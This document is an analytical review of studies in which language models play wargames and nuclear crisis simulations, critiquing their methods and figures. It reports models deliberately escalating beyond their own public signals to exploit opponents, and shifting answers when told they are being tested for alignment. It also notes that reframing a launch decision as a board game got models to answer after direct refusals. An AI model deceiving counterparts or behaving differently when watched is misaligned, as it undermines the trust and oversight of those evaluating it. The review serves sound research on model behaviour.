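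An equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but it may earn less than a strategy that exploits a particular opponent's mistakes. One of the games uses only a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. When the other player bets, the holder of the queen has to decide whether that player has the king or is bluffing with the jack. GPT-6 Astra worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with the jack bluffs 9/13 of the time (about 69 per cent). But Llama 3.3 70B called every bet when it held the queen, so each of Astra's bluffs against it lost six chips. Equilibrium play makes up for these losses on average, because Llama also loses chips when it calls a player who has the king. But a player who knew that Llama always called would have bet with the king and never bluffed with the jack. Astra had the highest rating over all 50 games, yet in this one, where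 it met at most three opponents, it did 0.95 chips worse than the average model. Every match was a single deal, so Astra had no chance to learn that Llama didn't fold.

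## How well do language models predict each other in simulated nuclear crises?

The first researchers to put language models in charge of simulated states recorded what the models did, but not what the models expected their rivals to do. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model run fictional nations for 14 turns. Each turn, the nations chose from a fixed list of 27 actions, from trade negotiations to a full nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated, sometimes suddenly and even when the simulation began without a conflict. Their average escalation scores were higher at the end than at the start, though most of these increases could have been due to chance.

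In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the results of a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash commanded rival nuclear powers and had to predict each other's moves.

### Twenty-one crises

Each of the three models played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear weapons, and State Beta had a much larger army. Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

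The models chose from 30 options, which they saw only as verbal descriptions. For scoring, Payne gave each option a value:

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, demonstrations and threats |
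| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of an all-out nuclear attack |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty. It then predicted which option the opponent would choose, giving its reasons and level of confidence. Next, it publicly signalled what it intended to do. Finally, it privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal, and explained how the action fitted its prediction.

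Both players did this at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn ended, so each had to base its forecast on earlier turns. The prompt listed the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns and kept major betrayals on record for longer.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose an option valued at 125 or more, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps higher. The simulation disclosed the accident to that model but showed its opponent only the action.

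### How accurate were the forecasts?

Payne reports the following results for the whole tournament:

| Model | Forecasts | Mean absolute error | Within 50 points | Bias | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | 66% | −6 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | 51% | −55 | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | 59% | +43 | 11% |

The bias is the opponent's action minus the model's forecast, averaged over all forecasts. On average, GPT-5.2's opponents acted 43 points more aggressively than it predicted, while Gemini's acted 55 points less aggressively. Claude's overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out.

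Payne calls the models generally accurate predictors, but his paper doesn't compare them with a naive baseline, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action. We therefore can't tell whether Claude's error of 85 points is better or worse than that baseline's. Payne has put the results of the games online, so someone could work this out.

Some of the forecasts were easy. The table covers about 650 forecasts, or nearly two for each turn, so it must include the games between copies of the same model. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns and supplied 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts, and neither side went above 125, the lowest nuclear alert. No model chose a concession at any point in the tournament, so a forecast of 60 on every turn of that game would never have been off by more than 65 points.

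The share of forecasts within 50 points is also hard to interpret, because the options are unevenly spaced. All twelve options from 0 to 100 are within 50 points of "Limited Military Probing", which has a value of 50. A model that predicted this option would count as right whether its opponent sent a diplomatic protest or ordered a general mobilisation. Between 250 and 850, neighbouring options are at least 75 points apart, so only a forecast of the exact option counts as right. A model could therefore score well with rough forecasts of conventional turns while often being wrong about nuclear ones.

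Payne probably compared each forecast with the opponent's action after any accident. If so, the results make the forecasts look worse than they were, because a model that correctly predicted the move its opponent chose would still have been counted wrong when the simulation changed that move.

Inconsistent opponents probably don't explain Gemini's large prediction error, because it mostly faced Claude and GPT-5.2, whose actions came within 50 points of their signals 72 and 75 per cent of the time. Gemini's own actions did so only half the time, and Claude and GPT-5.2 each had to predict it in six games.

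Better forecasting went with more wins overall, but not in the games with deadlines. Leaving out the games between copies, the models had these records:

| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

Payne takes Claude's good forecasts and good results as a sign that the models' reasoning informed their decisions. This is weak evidence because there were only three models, and the best forecaster overall won the smallest share of the deadline games. His main text presents the three models' average forecast errors as results from the games without deadlines, but the number of forecasts matches only the whole tournament. He gives no separate errors for the deadline games, so the only evidence that forecasts failed near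 deadlines comes from individual cases.

GPT-5.2 expected too much restraint from its opponents, which may explain its four losses without a deadline. But it also wrote that it wanted to win back territory while avoiding nuclear use, so it might have held back even with perfect forecasts. Payne suspects that this caution came from training on human ratings, which rewards a model for answers that people find helpful and harmless, but he acknowledges that he can't prove this without knowing more about how OpenAI trained it.

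### When past behaviour misled the forecaster

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78 on the ladder, while Claude's averaged 187 and Gemini's 183. With a deadline, GPT-5.2's average rose to 200, while the other two averages barely changed.

In one game, GPT-5.2 and Claude were competing for mineral deposits, and the scenario stated that whoever held more territory at the end of turn 15 would get everything. For five turns, GPT-5.2 had announced major conventional operations, valued at 80, and then carried them out. On turn 15, Claude noted this perfect consistency, saw no incentive for GPT-5.2 to change tactics and wrongly predicted the same action again.

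GPT-5.2 was behind. It reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover and would certainly lose without a nuclear strike. It used a tactical nuclear weapon, valued at 450, and won.

Claude's forecast matched the naive rule's and missed by 370 points. Claude had the information it needed to do better: the deadline, the victory rule and who was ahead. It based its forecast on GPT-5.2's past actions, when it would have been more useful to consider what a losing player could still do on the last turn.

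In another game, Claude came closer to recognising the danger. On turn 11 of 12, it was almost four points ahead, and a five-point lead would have won it the game. It wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed to face constraints on using nuclear weapons, but that desperation might override them. It then predicted a nuclear demonstration (valued at 250), but GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out attack (850) and went on to win.

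Payne concludes that the models recognised signs of danger but still forecast restraint. This is hard to judge because each model had to name a single option. Suppose Claude put the chance of a demonstration at 70 per cent and the chance of the much larger threat at 30 per cent. It would have been right to name the demonstration, but its forecast would have left out the 30 per cent risk. A probability for each option would have shown whether Claude had taken the danger into account.

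The most extreme case came in a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini with a deadline of 20 turns. GPT-5.2's last three turns were as follows:

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725, which an accident raised to 1000 |

Gemini had identified GPT-5.2's tendency to do less than it announced. For turn 19, it predicted an all-out conventional war, valued at 100, reasoning that its nuclear superiority would deter GPT-5.2 from going further. GPT-5.2 chose a strike valued at 725, so the prediction was 625 points too low. The naive rule, which assumes that a model repeats its last move, would have predicted 80 and missed by 645. Gemini's reasoning about deterrence therefore improved on the rule by only 20 points.

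Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting the reputation it had built, although elsewhere he leaves open whether this was intentional. The record doesn't show that it was, and GPT-5.2 could have surprised Gemini without working out what Gemini expected. GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 matched the strike it chose, though Gemini couldn't see the signal in time. Its stated reasons for the strike were that it was losing territory and expected Gemini to expand its own nuclear attacks.

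### A deliberate strategy that looked like incompetence

Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low. Below 200 on the escalation ladder, 84 per cent of its actions matched its signals. Between 200 and 500, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled, as were 60 per cent of those above 500. At least some of this was deliberate. In a passage quoted in Payne's essay *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Claude writes that its rival probably expects restraint and that a dramatic escalation will exploit this mistake.

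By turn 7 of one game, GPT-5.2 had noticed that Claude kept escalating further than it said it would. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude either couldn't foresee how others would interpret its choices or couldn't control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 lost the game decisively. Payne calls its diagnosis projection, the mistake of assuming that others think as you do. In his view, GPT-5.2 valued consistency so much that it failed to imagine an opponent breaking its word on purpose.

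But GPT-5.2's explanation was more reasonable than this suggests, because players in this game could lose control of their escalation through accidents. Payne's percentages, applied to the number of turns each model played, give about 105 actions that went at least 50 points beyond the player's signal. If his figures count actions as changed by accidents, as his account of GPT-5.2's turn 19 does, the tournament's 46 accidents could explain up to 44 per cent of these cases. In at least one game against GPT-5.2 in the same kind of scenario, Claude had an accident by turn 5.

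GPT-5.2 erred by considering only explanations in which Claude had made a mistake. Whether Claude had exceeded its signals by mistake or on purpose hardly mattered for predicting its next move, since it would be likely to do so again either way. The distinction mattered more for choosing a response, because restraint may calm an opponent that escalated by mistake but gives an opportunity to one that did so deliberately.

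None of the models ever told an opponent that an escalation was unintended, although their prompts included an invitation to do so. Some considered using the accident to look more dangerous. Opponents generally took accidents for deliberate aggression, which was often a sensible guess because players frequently chose to escalate further than they had signaled.

### How much came from the prompts?

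Payne's instructions required every model, in the first step of each turn, to judge whether its opponent's signals matched its actions, how well the opponent predicted the model's moves and how well the opponent understood itself. Yet Payne writes that the models generated these assessments "unprompted as part of their decision process". The assessments can still be informative, but they don't show that the models would have assessed their opponents without being told to.

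The models also took some of what they said about each other from the prompts. On turn 3 of one game, GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leadership as erratic, given to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. Payne presents this as one of several characterisations that "emerged organically" and largely matched how the models behaved. But GPT-5.2 was largely repeating its briefing for State Alpha, which had already described the leader of Gemini's state, Beta, as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and "dangerously high" in risk tolerance.

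Gemini's remarks about using its reputation for unpredictability as a weapon have a similar source. It made several of them while playing Beta's leader, whose profile says that his unpredictable behaviour keeps adversaries guessing. Claude made a similar remark in the same role, so both models may just have been playing the character.

Payne points out that each model played both states and kept its distinctive style in either role. This is good reason to think the briefings didn't determine the models' overall behaviour, but a model that paraphrases its briefing still hasn't shown insight into its opponent. Claude's description of GPT-5.2 as a bluffer is better evidence of insight, because Claude cited two nuclear signals that GPT-5.2 had failed to act on during the game.

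### How much escalation came from the rules?

Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was wider. A player that made a concession would therefore have lost territory by widening the gap. Nuclear strikes against conventional forces gave an extra advantage.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this remarkable and suggests that training may have left models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding was a bad way to win under the rules. It's not clear that the prompts explained the formula, but the models could track changes in territory from turn to turn, and Claude recognized when a large lead had brought it close to total victory.

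Another rule made the first use of nuclear weapons especially valuable. Until either side had used one, the simulation counted a threat of all-out attack, valued at 850 points, as only 350 when it calculated territory. A player who made that threat against an opponent at 350 therefore gained nothing. After the first use by either side, the threat counted in full and gave the player a 500-point lead.

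The scenarios' wording also encouraged nuclear use. One warned that the opponent might soon launch a nuclear attack and told the player that success required decisive nuclear action. Another mentioned the taboo against nuclear weapons, then said that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Both scenarios also had deadlines, so, as Payne acknowledges, it's impossible to fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the story.

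Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it, on turn 4 of the scenario that called for decisive nuclear action. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose actions valued at 950 and 725, and accidents raised both to 1000, the value for all-out war. Payne writes in a few footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it didn't. His table of how often each model crossed each threshold still lists all-out war in 14 per cent of GPT-5.2's games and 7 per cent of Gemini's.

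Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and they happened in 18 of the 21 games. Real accidents can also make an action less aggressive, as when a weapon fails or an order to attack never arrives. Both of GPT-5.2's accidental wars ended their games at once, so it could not explain itself and its opponent could not respond.

Other experiments confirm that the set-up strongly affects how models behave. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), a model advises the only nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game, where launching guarantees victory and nobody can retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when its side was already certain to win. It had seemed almost passive in the games without deadlines, so its restraint there evidently depended on the situation.

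Small changes to the prompt's wording also affected the launch rate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt. The rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent added an instruction to write out all its reasoning in English, and was 37 per cent when the instruction specified Japanese instead. The opponent couldn't affect the outcome, so these results don't measure how well the models predict others.

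*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on single decisions with no score to win. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. The highest rate of actual nuclear use was 1.9 per cent. The state being advised also mattered, as seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

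The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. This inconsistency limits how well anyone could predict these models, because even someone who understood a model perfectly could give only the odds of each choice. For the same reason, some of the outcomes in Payne's 21 games might change if the models played them again.

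### Two different figures of 95 per cent

Much of the publicity about the tournament concerned the figure of 95 per cent, which appears in the paper for two different results. In 95 per cent of the games, both sides engaged in at least nuclear signalling, which can be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Payne also reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. Each figure represents 20 of the 21 games.

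Even careful readers have mixed up the details of Payne's paper. Panda and Reddie give 95 per cent as the share of games in which at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, but signalling occurred in every game. Singer (2026), *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, says the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which sounds like 95 per cent of their decisions. The appendix to Payne's paper counts only 28 nuclear strikes (actions at 450 or above) that were followed by another turn, out of roughly 600 decisions that could have qualified. Strikes on the final turn of a game would add some more.

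The figure for tactical use is also slightly imprecise, because it covers every action valued at 450 or more, including threats of all-out attack, in which nobody fires a weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a state apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so fewer than 20 games may have included an actual strike.

The figures on deterrence vary in a similar way. Payne's essay says that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, 25 per cent is the rate after nuclear actions of any kind, including alerts. For actions at 450 or above, the main text gives 18 per cent and an appendix gives 14 per cent. These rates are all low, but they come from a game in which backing down meant losing territory.

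### What can these games teach us about people?

Panda and Reddie object that these games yield data on language models, not people. A wargame with people can show how professional experience, personal attitudes to risk and group discussion shape a decision, and researchers can ask the players afterwards why they acted as they did. A contest between models lacks these human influences, and it's difficult to establish the reasons for a model's choices.

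They also think we should expect models to escalate, given their training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats, commitment and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are unlikely to become training data. Rivera and colleagues had suggested a simpler version of this explanation and said it needed testing.

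A shortage of texts on de-escalation could plausibly make models escalate, but neither article tests this, and Panda and Reddie admit that their reasoning about the causes is uncertain. The shortage doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, or why one model in the study by Jensen and colleagues chose nuclear options nearly three times as often as another. The tournament's rewards for escalation could also have produced much of the same behaviour. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on different amounts of writing about restraint and have them play the same game.

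Payne suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this restraint without removing it completely, since GPT-5.2 still tried to limit its strikes to military targets. They also say that he blames this training for making models prone to escalate, which is close to the opposite of his suggestion.

Payne doesn't claim that the tournament predicts how a human crisis would unfold. He describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. He also expected newer models to replace the ones he tested soon, and they have. He thinks the research matters partly because AI already helps with intelligence analysis and other military work, so people need to know how it reasons under pressure. In his essay, he extends this argument to any use where mistakes would be serious,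 because a model that manages its reputation or takes more risks in some situations could also do so outside a war game.

This argument holds even though the players aren't human, because it is about the models themselves. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under deadlines, which is a good reason not to judge a model's restraint from a single kind of test. Panda and Reddie agree that such games can teach us about what Payne calls machine psychology.

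Their objection is stronger against his claims about theories of human conflict. For example, Payne writes that the tournament validates the central insight of the strategist Herman Kahn, that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage in a nuclear crisis. But the simulation awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so the rules largely determined this result. The models had also probably learned from Kahn and other strategists, so their similar reasoning is weak evidence that those theories are true of people.

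Leo Keay's related criticism, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, is that the tournament offers limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from wargames. Nuclear use in his simulations was usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Keay notes that exercises with people also pointed to nuclear use when a state was losing a war but not facing destruction. But he had given the model findings from wargames, so this agreement may not be independent confirmation. He recommends using such simulations to explore possible paths, not to predict outcomes.

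Payne is more hopeful that models could stand in for people in some research, since they can play thousands of games that would be too expensive or impossible to run with human players. He says this depends on calibration, meaning finding out where the models' reasoning matches human reasoning and where it differs. His tournament had no human players, so that comparison has to come from other studies.

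## Do language models choose as human experts do in crisis wargames?

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same fictional crisis to 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The models are now several generations old, so the results describe past systems, but they still matter because nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models.

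The experts came from the armed forces, intelligence, government and academia, and played in 48 teams. The game is set in 2026. Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and have fired on one of its helicopters. Each team advises the president, who wants to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

In the first move, the team sets the rules for opening fire and decides how far to rely on a new AI-guided defence system. In the second, the team chooses a response after the system has killed Chinese militia members, which happens whatever the team recommended. The two moves offer 21 actions in total, and a team can select as many as it likes. The researchers varied the system's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction to the deaths.

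To simulate each team, a single model wrote a discussion among six players, about 1,050 words per move, and then stated the team's choices. The prompt included an age, a career and other details for each player, based on the real participants, and an instruction to match human behaviour as accurately as possible. Each model played 80 games, none of them against people, so the study tested how well models imitate human players.

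### Where the choices agreed

Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the experts' choices and GPT-3.5's on 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. They call this considerable high-level agreement, but with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a true gap of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected. Any action that both the experts and the model almost never choose will also count as a match.

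Counting matches with the human experts' choices gives firing on a ship the same weight as gathering intelligence. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, yet its rate of firing on Chinese vessels was 23 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, and its rate of calling up civilian reserves was 52 points higher. It also fired more often when the prompt included the president's priorities, although one of them was to avoid escalation. It may have treated the order to protect American lives as a reason to fire first.

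In the first move, all three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often had the AI system pick targets while a person decided whether to fire. In the second move, all three models chose to increase arms production more often than the experts did.

In the simulated discussions, players made short statements, nearly always agreed and rarely responded to what others had said, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion didn't help. Even so, more dialogue brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to overshoot it. More dialogue also led all three models to choose more actions, which took them further from the experts.

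How often a group chooses each action doesn't show how one team's choices fit together. Lamparth and colleagues therefore checked whether teams that began aggressively stayed aggressive:

| Players | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

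On this measure, GPT-4 resembled the experts most, although GPT-3.5 had matched them on more actions. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are crude. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory, and even preserving the status quo counts as aggressive, so high percentages of aggressive choices were almost inevitable.

Forty-eight teams is a lot for a wargame. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a similar Taiwan Strait exercise in which only one human committee and an unmodified GPT-4 managed the same crisis side by side. With a single committee, we can't tell whether a difference between its choices and GPT-4's reflects how people differ from models or just how that committee differs from other people.

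### Matching a group and predicting its members

Suppose teams of experts choose option A 60 per cent of the time and option B 40 per cent, and a simulator reproduces this split exactly. The chance that a given team and the simulator both choose A is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, and the chance that both choose B is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. The simulator therefore agrees with the team only 52 per cent of the time. A simulator that always chose A would agree 60 per cent of the time, even though it would badly misrepresent how the group chooses.

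To do better than that, a predictor has to know what makes teams differ. Suppose that half of the teams are hawkish and choose A 90 per cent of the time, while the other half are cautious and choose A 30 per cent of the time. The overall split is still 60 to 40, but someone who can tell the teams apart can use the difference:

| Method | How often it says A | Agreement with a given team |
|---|---|---|
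| Reproduce the group's split | 60% | 52% |
| Always say A | 100% | 60% |
| Say A for hawkish teams and B for cautious ones | 50% | 80% |

The best predictor in this example doesn't reproduce the group's split. Two human teams drawn at random would agree with each other 52 per cent of the time, the same rate at which the perfect imitator agrees with a human team, so on this one choice the imitator is as good a stand-in as another human team. That may be enough for a planner who wants to see the range of decisions an American team might make, but it is much less useful to anyone facing one particular team.

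### Whose characteristics changed?

Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether the simulated players' personal details affected the models' choices. Changing the mix of ages, genders and careers made no significant difference for any model. The researchers then described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, and again found no significant difference in either move for any model.

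Payne, whose nuclear tournament came two years later, mistakenly summarises this as models being "unable to model meaningful variation in opponent characteristics". The pacifists and sociopaths were on the simulated American team, whose decisions the model was writing, and the opponent was China.

China's behaviour did vary, and it affected the choices of the experts and of all three models. In one version of the second move, Xi Jinping has secretly said that the time is ripe to take Taiwan, and China claims control of the surrounding sea and air. In the other, China condemns the killings but calls for calm, and its boats withdraw. The models didn't have to infer this difference, because the briefing stated what China was doing and, in the first version, what its leader wanted.

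The result about pacifists and sociopaths still matters for prediction, because a simulator that produces much the same decisions for both can't distinguish hawkish teams from cautious ones, so it can't reach the 80 per cent in the example. An analyst who used such a model to simulate the Chinese leadership might have the same problem, though the experiment didn't test this.

The set-up may also partly explain the failure. The prompt made every player a senior official with orders from the president, which may have affected the responses more than a short description of each player's character did. One model also wrote all six players' parts. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that further training a separate model for each player might make the players' backgrounds matter more, but would take much more computing.

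### The same crisis in the models' own words

A fixed list of actions can make answers look more alike than they are. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) removed the list from a slightly modified version of the same wargame. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models to recommend a course of action in their own words.

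In each simulation, a model answered the same prompt 20 times, giving 190 pairs of answers. The researchers compared each pair using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, matches it with the most similar word in the other text, and combines the similarities into one score. To calculate inconsistency, the researchers subtracted each pair's score from 1 and averaged the results. Inconsistency is 0 for identical answers and about 1 for unrelated ones.

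The researchers altered other texts in known ways to learn what intermediate scores meant. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average inconsistency of 0.08, and rearranging sentences produced 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible produced 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning.

All five models exceeded this threshold. GPT-4 was the most inconsistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the least so. Hiding the countries' names made little difference for most models. The answers became more alike after the American ship misfired, perhaps because a specific incident leaves fewer sensible responses.

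The score doesn't measure how much a difference would matter in a crisis. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, although both plans included taking the dispute to the United Nations and proposing talks with China. One also included withdrawing the damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now, while the other included spending $200 million to speed up the delivery of automated defences. Both plans are fairly cautious. An order to fire and a similarly worded order to hold fire could well score lower, since changing a text's meaning while keeping its wording produced an average score of only 0.37.

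Shrivastava and colleagues also give no human figure for comparison, so we don't know whether the models vary more than people, who disagree about crises too. Researchers could in principle find out by scoring the expert teams' plans from the original game in the same way, since the teams wrote them in their own words.

Whether inconsistency is a flaw depends on whom the model replaces. If it stands in for one official, a single run could misrepresent what it would usually recommend, so a planner would need many runs. If it stands in for a population of officials, its answers should vary, but for the reasons that people's answers vary. An admiral and a diplomat may disagree because they learned different things in their careers, whereas a model's answers to the same prompt differ because it picks each word partly at random.

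A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but lowering it didn't make the answers consistent. Shrivastava and colleagues found that answers from the OpenAI models still differed in meaning at a temperature of 0.2, below the default of 1. At a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most likely word, the answers still differed when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. Two planners who describe the same crisis in slightly different words could therefore get different advice.

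Newer models are also inconsistent, even when they choose from a fixed list. Jensen and colleagues asked every question in their nuclear benchmark five times, and at least four of the five answers agreed on only 67 per cent of the escalation prompts.

### How firm is the tendency to escalate?

If a model escalates because it believes its adversaries would exploit restraint, its behaviour should depend mainly on what it learns about them. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested changes that a user with no technical background could make. They reused the game by Rivera and colleagues and played each version ten times, with copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, running all eight nations.

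The game scores every action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average scores per nation were as follows:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words on how adversaries may react | just under 6 | 8% |
| Instruction to think about balancing goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
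| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature because users can easily control escalation. But one prompt can more than halve escalation, which suggests that another could increase it. The study had no human players, so it doesn't show which of these scores is closest to what experts would get. It also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals.

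The most effective instruction told the model to think about de-escalation strategies before acting, and added nothing new about the other nations. The smallest effect came from the 50 words about adversaries, which warned that they may see offensive weapons as a threat or misinterpret what others do. This suggests that beliefs about the adversary were not the main cause of the escalation, at least in this model.

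The effect of temperature is harder to interpret. Lowering it makes the model stick more closely to its most likely choices, without adding any information about its adversaries. Much of the escalation may therefore have come from choices to which the model assigned fairly low probability. Elbaum and Panter regard Mistral-7B as a hard test because it has had little safety training, but it could equally be an easy one if a small model has weaker tendencies to overcome.

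A model that changes its behaviour may still have a settled view of its adversary. An officer ordered to look for a peaceful way out will also act differently, without thinking any better of the enemy. To separate goals from beliefs, researchers could have the model forecast the opponent's next move with and without the instruction. If the model's moves changed but its forecasts didn't, the instruction had affected its goals. Elbaum and Panter report no such forecasts.

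A change of goal also seemed to matter in a small test that League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. AI players commanded Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own agendas, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

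League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and treat the result as a reason for further experiments. Their players also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so the goal may not be the only reason their first two versions stayed more peaceful than Payne's tournament.

Even telling models that they are being tested can change their answers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. Each scenario described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost as low or high. In half of the trials, the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values".

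With this sentence, willingness fell for every model, from an average of 20.7 to 7.3. The largest drop was in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from 26.8 to 0.1. The models also weighed the facts differently. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. Nothing about the enemy had changed, so a study comparing these models with human experts could reach different conclusions depending on whether its prompt mentioned a test.

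How a task is described can even determine whether a model answers. In Touchent's study of nuclear launch decisions, several models refused when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic board game.

### Comparisons with newer models

The closest later comparison with people uses students instead of experts. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, the same material that students had used in four classroom exercises from American MBA programmes. Three exercises concerned the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth concerned a wildfire in the United States. In each round, groups of students playing governments or organisations made an economic, a security and a political choice, with three to six options for each.

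In the first round, the models chose the same option as the students from 25 per cent (Grok 4.1) to 54 per cent (Gemini 3) of the time. In the second, agreement ranged from 16 to 33 per cent. Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models approximate human decisions at first but diverge as the situation becomes more complex.

With three to six options, however, random guessing would agree with the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the models may have done no better than chance in the second round. There are also two simpler explanations for the decline. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. The students also discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the published prompt required the models to give their decisions for both rounds in a single answer, before they could see any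 results.

The first-round figures are harder to dismiss, at least for Gemini 3 and Claude, which both agreed with the students more than half the time. The number of decisions implies about one student group for each role, so the figures measure agreement with particular groups rather than with an average. We don't know how often a second group would have agreed with the first. If students tended to split 60 to 40 between two options, 54 per cent agreement would be about what another group would achieve.

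Each model also had instructions to act as an experienced intelligence analyst, but none to predict what students would choose. Differences between a model's choices and the students' may therefore reflect a poor understanding of people or simply a different policy preference.

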